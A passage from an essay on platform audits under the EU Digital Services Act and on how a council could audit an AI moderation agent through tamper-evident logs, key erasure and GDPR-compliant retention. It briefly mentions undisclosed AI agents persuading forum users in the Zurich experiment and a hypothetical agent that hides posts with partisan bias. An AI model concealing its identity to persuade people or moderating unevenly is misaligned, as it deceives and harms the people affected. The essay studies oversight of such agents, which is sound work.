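The percentages for obligations leave out those on which the auditor reached no verdict, which can make a platform look better. If an auditor judges 100 obligations and gives 10 negative verdicts, the negative share is 10%. If the next auditor declines to judge five of those ten and agrees on the rest, the share falls to 5 out of 95, or about 5%, although the platform has not changed. The second round also included four platforms that were new to the audits.

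Even the totals for a single year depend on who is counting. Zornetta's table covers the same 19 first-round reports as KPMG's. Its rows add up to 1,195 obligations with a verdict, of which the platforms met 89%, partly met 8% and failed 3%. The two counts must define or sort the verdicts differently. The gap between them, 17 percentage points for positive verdicts, is far larger than the 7-point improvement that KPMG reports. (Zornetta's table also shows no failures for the fashion retailer Zalando, although the article describes one.)

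### X replaces its auditor

The European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023 when the company's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reported in August 2024. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative verdicts on systemic risks, the risks a platform creates for society, such as harm to public debate. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendations, moderation and advertising. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it.

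X acted on some of the findings. X (2024) reported, for example, that it had repaired a contact page for EU authorities. But it rejected the recommendations on systemic risk because the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently from FTI. It hired BDO for the next audit.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises its members that they should often not reach a verdict on an obligation that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) followed this advice. It covers 75 obligations:

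| What BDO did | Obligations |
|---|---|
| Tested and gave a verdict | 51 |
| Assessed only the design of X's procedures, because X reported no occasion to use them | 14 |
| Gave no opinion, because of the Commission's investigation | 10 |

One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Surprisingly, a platform of X's size had no occasion to suspend anyone for this in ten months.

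BDO gave no negative verdict on any single obligation. Its overall opinion was formally negative because of the ten gaps, and BDO wrote that it would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". X (2025) repeated that remark in its published reply and pointed out that BDO had recommended no measures.

Albert thinks X tried to reset an already fragile system by hiring an auditor it could expect to withhold opinions. Albert worries about audit capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check.

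The episode proves that Article 37 lets a platform replace a critical auditor with one that will not judge the disputed points, but it doesn't prove that X changed auditors for that reason. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically, and X may have had ordinary reasons such as price. Not all platforms avoid FTI. AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors between the two rounds, moved from KPMG to FTI, according to the reports that Zornetta cites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has also rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors two years running.

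The change doesn't show that FTI was right and BDO wrong, either. FTI had found that X's transparency reports broke the rules, and a year later BDO gave them no negative verdict. X may have improved its reports, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy. FTI could be lenient too. Zornetta notes that FTI judged that X was giving researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings.

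The large firms' reason for not giving a verdict is weak. Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator might later know more. An auditor could give a verdict on the available evidence and say what might change it. FTI showed that a verdict is possible by judging the disputed obligations despite the investigation.

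### Who sets the standard

The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but does not give a number. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. EY, which audits Facebook, does not assess whether seven is the right number. Its contract with Meta excludes opinions on legal interpretation, and its report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO's report on X similarly makes X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks.

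Auditors can miss problems if they don't establish what the law requires. The law gives users the right to a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook's version of this option was "non-sticky", meaning the choice did not last. EY's report does not raise the problem, and Holznagel suspects this is because EY never worked out what the law required of such an option.

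Zornetta quotes a description of such benchmarks as an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". The large audit firms themselves had told the Commission that leaving the criteria to auditors would make audits harder to compare and might undermine their independence. Zornetta proposes that regulators, platforms, auditors and civil society develop common standards together. For the planning forum, the council should publish its definition of "participant" in the declaration so that residents can object to it before a dispute arises.

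Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how auditors test systems that use AI. They compared the auditors' methods in the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (about 180 pages in all) on three subjects: users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team then recorded the method, evidence, stated limitations and verdict for each platform and subject.

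Auditors checked users' control over recommendations in very different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but gave no measure of how much the recommendations changed. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to find. TikTok's auditors said they could not establish whether the settings had worked throughout the year, because they lacked evidence about all the changes to the system.

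On advertising to minors, YouTube's auditors wrote that they had checked its classification of users as minors or adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. Meta relied on users' stated ages.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limitations tended to give negative verdicts, while those who made unsupported claims gave positive ones. If that pattern is general, auditors' clients benefit from vagueness. But the sample is only four reports. EY wrote three of them, and the two on Meta's platforms are nearly identical. The study leaves out FTI's report on X, the only one in that round with negative verdicts on systemic risks. The researchers saw only the public versions, which may omit some of the auditors' technical testing.

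The proposed remedy is to test platforms with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that state different ages, have them browse in the same way and compare the advertisements they receive. This method resembles the invented test posts for the planning forum and doesn't depend on what the platform chooses to hand over.

### What auditors and researchers can see

Article 37 gives auditors a strong formal right of access. Platforms must give them access to data, premises, staff and computer systems, and must not interfere with their choice of samples. Zornetta read the public versions of all 19 first-round reports and compared the verdicts on each transparency obligation to find out how well auditors could verify platforms' transparency claims.

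Seven of the 19 platforms did not get a clean verdict on their basic transparency reports. Zalando's auditors applied the company's own counting method to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published. This check is one of the most useful in the reports because it tests a public claim against the underlying records. LinkedIn's auditors had a right to see everything but could not reach a verdict, because the company had no documented list of the systems and steps that produced its figures.

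Auditors can also lack access because people refuse to talk to them. X declined a live discussion with FTI about its moderators' qualifications and language skills, and FTI gave it a negative verdict on its obligation in that area.

Auditors sometimes overlooked evidence that was already public. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained no decision by X marked as automated. FTI nevertheless found X fully compliant with its duty to submit decisions to that database. Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared the two sources, although outside researchers had done so without special access.

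Article 40 of the act provides a separate route to platform data for researchers whom the platform neither appoints nor pays. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers at recognised institutions can apply for data that the largest platforms do not publish. They apply through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and has launched a portal for applications. Article 40 also covers access to data that is already public.

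There is little evidence yet of how the route to non-public data works. X reported no requests from approved researchers between August 2024 and June 2025, but that period ended before the Commission adopted the detailed rules. KPMG counted no negative verdicts on Article 40 in the second round, but this is weak evidence of compliance because, as KPMG notes, auditors had done only limited testing.

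The record on public data is clearer and less encouraging. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). That was about two and a half years after the investigation began, too long a wait for a researcher who wanted to study an agent during an election campaign.

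Article 40 would not help the writer of post 212, because it covers only the largest platforms and is meant for research on systemic risks, not for disputes over single posts.

### Who decides what the public reads

An auditor with full access may still be unable to share its findings with the public. Under Article 42 of the act, the platform publishes the audit report and can redact confidential parts. BDO wrote its report solely for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and forbids anyone to reproduce or refer to it without BDO's written permission, except as X's legal duty to publish requires. The report also withholds the contract between X and BDO as confidential. By contrast, the published contract for EY's report on Facebook shows that EY had agreed not to interpret the law.

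Regulators can also keep documents from the public. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for refusing access to X's risk assessment. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission had relied on general arguments for secrecy when it should have assessed the document individually. The Commission had argued that releasing the document could undermine its investigation. That concern is reasonable for some passages but not obviously for a whole report.

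For the planning forum, the auditor's contract should say that the auditor, not the council, publishes the verdict and the reasons for it. The council could have two weeks to correct factual errors and ask for personal details to be removed, but it should not be able to veto the report.

### Why accept a log that nobody can edit?

Large platforms accept audits because the law requires them and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches. Most operators of forum agents face no such pressure and would need another reason to give up control of their logs.

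The council's best reason to anchor its log with outsiders is that it can't use an editable log to prove it acted honestly. If it hid post 212 honestly but could have rewritten the entry afterwards, its log looks the same as one from a council that cheated. By anchoring the log, the council gives up the ability to rewrite entries, which it did not intend to use, and gets evidence that residents can believe. The log may also help the council in a dispute with its supplier, for example if the agent started hiding harmless posts after a model update.

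But the log will also expose honest mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly hides 40 posts in a year and only five of the writers complain. The council would have to explain only five mistakes if it kept no log, but any critic who obtained a log could find all 40. Bluesky is similarly exposed because its published labels let Singh and colleagues estimate how many harmful posts it misses. Nobody outside Facebook can make the same estimate for Facebook, whose moderation may be better or worse.

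A declared error rate would reduce this penalty, since 40 mistakes among 2,000 hidden posts (2%) would be within a promised limit of 5%. Communities could also admit only agents that keep a tamper-evident log, so that careful operators do not compete against operators who keep no record. Over time, residents might treat a refusal to keep one as a bad sign.

That pressure works only on agents that people know about. An undisclosed agent looks like a person, so its operator doesn't appear to be refusing an audit. Disclosure can also get an operator excluded from the discussion, as it would have for the Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView.

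An operator might also fear that a label would make its agent less persuasive. The Zurich experiment doesn't show whether it would, because none of its three conditions used labelled accounts. A fair test would randomly assign readers to see the same replies with or without the label, and measure trust separately from changes of opinion, since someone can distrust a speaker and still find the argument convincing. If labels do reduce influence, operators who want influence have a reason not to declare their agents. Rules that apply only to declared agents, such as a duty to keep a log, would strengthen that reason. A community that demands logs therefore has to look for undeclared agents too, and punish hiding an agent more severely than the mistakes found in a log.

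### Auditors for a small forum

The council's forum is far too small for Article 37, so the council and the residents would have to find an auditor themselves. There are four plausible candidates:

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The platform company | Its servers hold an independent record of the agent's actions | The council is its customer, and its own software may be at fault |
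| A university | Technical skill and a habit of publishing | Slow, and may want a publishable result more than a routine check |
| A paid firm | Can meet a deadline and sign a contract | Costs money, and may want the council's next contract |
| The members | Know the discussion and have the most reason to look closely | Many have already taken sides on the depot |

The platform company is better suited to supplying evidence than to judging it. It can give the server record to someone else, who compares it with the council's log. A university is probably the best choice for checking hashes or re-running an open-weight model, which could be a student project. But the Zurich case shows that a university can have its own interests in an online discussion.

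Members can do some of the work themselves. At one minute per post, checking a random sample of 150 posts takes two and a half hours. To limit bias, the forum could draw five residents by lot, exclude anyone with a financial interest in the site, and publish each panelist's vote on each post. The draw could still produce a lopsided panel. If 70% of the residents oppose Calder Homes's plan, all five panelists would be opponents about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The forum could avoid this by drawing two members from each side and one who has taken no position.

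A paid firm is worth considering if the dispute could go to court, or if nobody else has the time. The council could pay a fixed fee to the residents' association before the audit starts, and the association could appoint the firm for three years, so that the council could not dismiss it after a critical first report.

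## Privacy and the people whose words are in the log

Anyone who audits the council's agent will read what residents wrote. The agent based its midday summary on 38 posts, and a useful log also has an entry for every post it examined and left alone. If the entries contain the full text, the log will keep posts that their writers later delete. It will also keep the phone number in the post that the agent hid at 09:12, even though the agent did so to protect the resident.

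If the council deleted a resident's words from a hash-chained entry, the entry's hash would change and the deletion would look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing each entry's content outside the chain, which holds only a hash of the content and a few details, such as the time and the tool the agent used. The council could then delete the content, and the chain would still pass every check.

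### Guessing a short comment

A short post can be guessed from its hash as easily as a short prompt can. Suppose a Calder Homes employee posts "The survey found asbestos" and deletes it a minute later. The forum still shows that she deleted post 188, and the council has published that post's hash. Her manager can list a few thousand sentences she might have written, hash each one and look for a match. The manager needs the exact wording, but a computer can try many variations.

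Phone numbers are even easier to recover. If someone remembers everything in the 09:12 post except the nine-digit phone number, there are a billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash them all in about a second.

As with a secret prompt, the remedy is for the software to put a random value in front of each post before hashing it, and to keep that value with the text, outside the log. The manager then has to guess the random value as well as the sentence, which isn't feasible. Each post needs its own value, because an auditor given a shared value to check post 212 could use it to test guesses about every other post.

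Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the content itself and do not describe adding a random value. An outsider would have to guess all the other details in the entry too, but a council employee might know most of them. An operator who adapts their recorder for a forum should therefore add random values.

### A separate key for each entry

The auditor still has to read some of the posts. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's content with its own key, so that the operator can reveal some entries without revealing the rest. They derive the keys with HKDF, a standard function that computes new keys from a secret and that nobody can practically reverse:

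K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_t,i = HKDF(K_t, i)

Here K_t is the key for batch t, and k_t,i is the key for entry i in that batch. If an auditor needs three entries out of a thousand, the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor names the three entries.
2. The council computes their keys from the master secret and hands over only those three.
3. The auditor decrypts the three entries, hashes their content and compares the results with the hashes in the log.
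4. The auditor checks those parts of the log against the anchor.

The three keys do not help the auditor compute the batch key or the keys to the other 997 entries. But anyone who obtains the batch key can compute every entry key in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the audit is cooperative, since a court could order the operator to hand over the batch key. If the council closes a batch every evening, that key opens a whole day of residents' posts. Hourly batches would limit exposure to an hour of posts, though the master secret would still open everything.

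Three entries may be enough to prove a breach, but showing that the agent treated both sides of the depot dispute equally takes a large sample of posts. Separate keys therefore protect residents best when the complaint is narrow.

### Erasing a post by destroying its key

If the council destroys every copy of the key to an encrypted post, nobody can read the post, even in old backups. But the council can recompute an entry key from the batch key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key too. The council could also recompute the batch key from the master secret, so it must re-encrypt everything it wants to keep and then replace the master secret.

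*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a tree of keys that makes it easier to erase a single item. The tree has the same shape as a Merkle tree but is computed from the top down. For eight entries, the software draws one random secret for the top and uses a hash function to derive two more from it, one for entries 1-4 and one for entries 5-8. It keeps splitting each group this way until every entry has its own key.

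To erase entry 5, the council keeps the secrets for 1-4 and 7-8 and the key for 6. It destroys the secret at the top of the tree, the secrets for 5-8 and 5-6, and the key for 5. The council can still derive the other seven keys from what it kept, but nobody can work back up the tree to recover the key for 5. In Ameur and colleagues' system, each erasure requires the operator to store at most 32 more secrets of 40 bytes each.

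The council must destroy the random value too, or anyone who has it could still test guesses against the hash. It should also encrypt residents' words separately from the agent's decisions. Otherwise, erasing the text of post 212 would also erase the record of which rule the agent cited. With separate encryption, an auditor could still see that the agent hid a post at 13:26 under rule 2, but not what the post said.

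A dishonest council might destroy the key to post 212 and claim that the post's writer had asked for this. The log should therefore have an entry giving the date and reason for each erasure, so that the writer can contradict a false entry.

### Copies in the agent's summaries

Destroying the key to a post does not erase what the agent wrote about it. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in conversations, had language models write the kind of notes and summaries that agents keep as memory, and then erased the original messages. With the largest model they tested, an attacker who later obtained all the files and the current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Even when each item had its own key, 67 secrets survived in what the model had written. They also found that mem0, a widely available memory program, keeps the text of deleted memories in its history.

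The paper's own system, Linera, derives the key to each summary from the keys to everything in the model's context when it wrote the summary. Erasing one message therefore makes every summary based on it unreadable too, and the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. However, a lot of harmless material also disappears. If people erase a share p of messages at random, a summary based on f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. Erasing 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time.

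If each logged summary covered 38 posts and residents erased 1% of their posts, the council would lose about 32% of the summaries, since the chance that none of a summary's posts had been erased is 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68. Ameur and colleagues suggest having the model write new memories from the messages that remain. That works for an assistant's memory but not for an audit log, because a summary written later is not evidence of what the agent originally posted. The council could lose a smaller share of the summaries by having the agent summarise fewer posts at a time.

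No storage method can recall copies that have already left the system. Residents may have screenshots, and the auditor may have a decrypted copy, so the auditor's contract should specify when to delete it.

### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, with exceptions such as data that someone needs for a legal claim. The closest official guidance for tamper-evident logs is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version in July 2026. Much of the reasoning also applies to any other record that nobody can edit.

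The EDPB says that personal data is still personal data after it has been encrypted, or hashed with a random value or secret key. A hash made without either generally does not protect the data enough on a public blockchain. If the operator destroys the original and the random value, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided that neither has leaked and the hash function remains secure.

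Although the guidelines seem to approve of erasing data by destroying its key, they also advise against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because it is often difficult to erase. They are more positive about "perfectly hiding" commitments, in which the published value could equally well have come from any text, so no amount of computing power could reveal the original. An ordinary hash with a random value does not have this guarantee.

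The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A newspaper that receives only the council's batch root might hold anonymous data, while the council, which has the posts and the random values, holds personal data. The EDPB also warns that re-identification tends to become easier over time, partly because of AI agents, and that anonymous data can become personal again. The guidelines are a draft that was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

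The law firm Slaughter and May asked in *When decentralisation meets regulation*, its briefing on the draft blockchain guidelines, whether destroying all the keys and random values could count as anonymisation or deletion. In its note on the final version, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the firm says the EDPB missed an opportunity to explain when encryption or hashing is enough. The EDPB (2026) says in its report on the public consultation that it did not adopt requests to recognise specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

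Bindschaedler and colleagues are also cautious and do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which proposes a protocol that also deletes content but keeps its hash, leaves the question to legal analysis in each jurisdiction. The council's safest course is probably to publish only batch roots, keep the hashes of individual posts in a private log, and destroy the texts, keys and random values when it no longer needs them.

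The council could not keep residents' words forever just because they ticked a box when they joined. If the council relies on consent, residents must be able to withdraw it without detriment, and the council must delete or anonymise their data when they do. The EDPB adds that consent can't restrict people's other data protection rights. It also rejects the idea that an operator may keep data for as long as a blockchain exists merely because the data can't be deleted from it.

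### When auditing an agent means watching people

People in a discussion may object to an auditor's log even if it is lawful, because a full record of what the agent read is also a record of everyone in the discussion. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), separates risks from effects that are certain. A leak of the log is a risk, but recording all of someone's communications is certain to affect their rights, even if they never leak. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that logs help audits but that excessive logs can lead to intrusive monitoring.

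The harm is greater on forums where people use pseudonyms. A member may mention a town in one thread, a job in another and an illness in a third. A log that gathers these posts under one account makes it easier to work out who the member is. The Zurich researchers used software to guess personal characteristics from old posts in much the same way. On a forum for people leaving abusive partners, merely revealing that someone is a member may be dangerous. People who know about the log may also stop writing honestly. Hicks points out that being watched can change how people behave, which is a good reason to treat records of people differently from records of software.

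But operators can exploit this objection. Hicks describes how Uber invoked privacy to impede drivers seeking information about the system that managed them. The council could likewise refuse to show an auditor the hidden posts "to protect residents", even though the writer of post 212 would be happy for the auditor to read it.

### Recording less

One compromise is to record only the agent's side. The log would show that the agent hid post 212 at 13:26 under version 1 of rule 2, but would not include the post. An auditor could still check the procedure, but not whether the post was an insult. The council could reduce this loss by keeping a hash of the post and sending the writer the random value used to make it. The writer could then prove the wording of post 212 by giving the auditor the text and the random value. But this works only for writers who come forward, so the auditor could not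 use it to compare how the agent treated supporters and opponents of the depot plan. The agent's side also contains other people's words whenever the agent quotes or summarises them.

Another option is to delete the texts soon. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* reports that the Spanish authority recommends setting retention periods, limiting logs and replacing names in them with pseudonyms. If the council deletes texts after two weeks, an auditor who arrives a month later can't read post 212, and a council with something to hide has a reason to delay the audit. A complaint should therefore suspend deletion. The auditor would need other texts to compare with post 212, but keeping the whole week's texts would preserve the words of people who never complained.

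A weekly audit would avoid much of this problem. An auditor could judge a random sample of posts from both sides, publish the totals and let the council delete the texts on schedule. The totals would preserve evidence of bias after the posts were deleted, although nobody could later check the auditor's judgement of each post.

Members could also decide for themselves whether to opt out, but the remaining posts may then give a misleading picture. The biased agent described earlier hid 36 of 45 insults by opponents of the plan but only 4 of 40 by supporters. If the writers of 35 of the 36 supporters' insults that it left visible opted out, the auditor would find that the agent had hidden 4 of 5, or 80%, the same share as for opponents. The writer of post 212 could opt in, but the auditor might also need the post it answered, whose writer may have opted out.

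A vote by the whole community avoids this distortion, although it can't override an individual's right to erasure. The planning forum might reasonably vote to keep encrypted texts for three months, since its members are debating a public decision. A support forum might reject any record of what its members write. In that case, it should not let an agent hide posts or ban people on its own. The agent could instead flag posts for a human moderator, who would make the decision and answer to the members for it.
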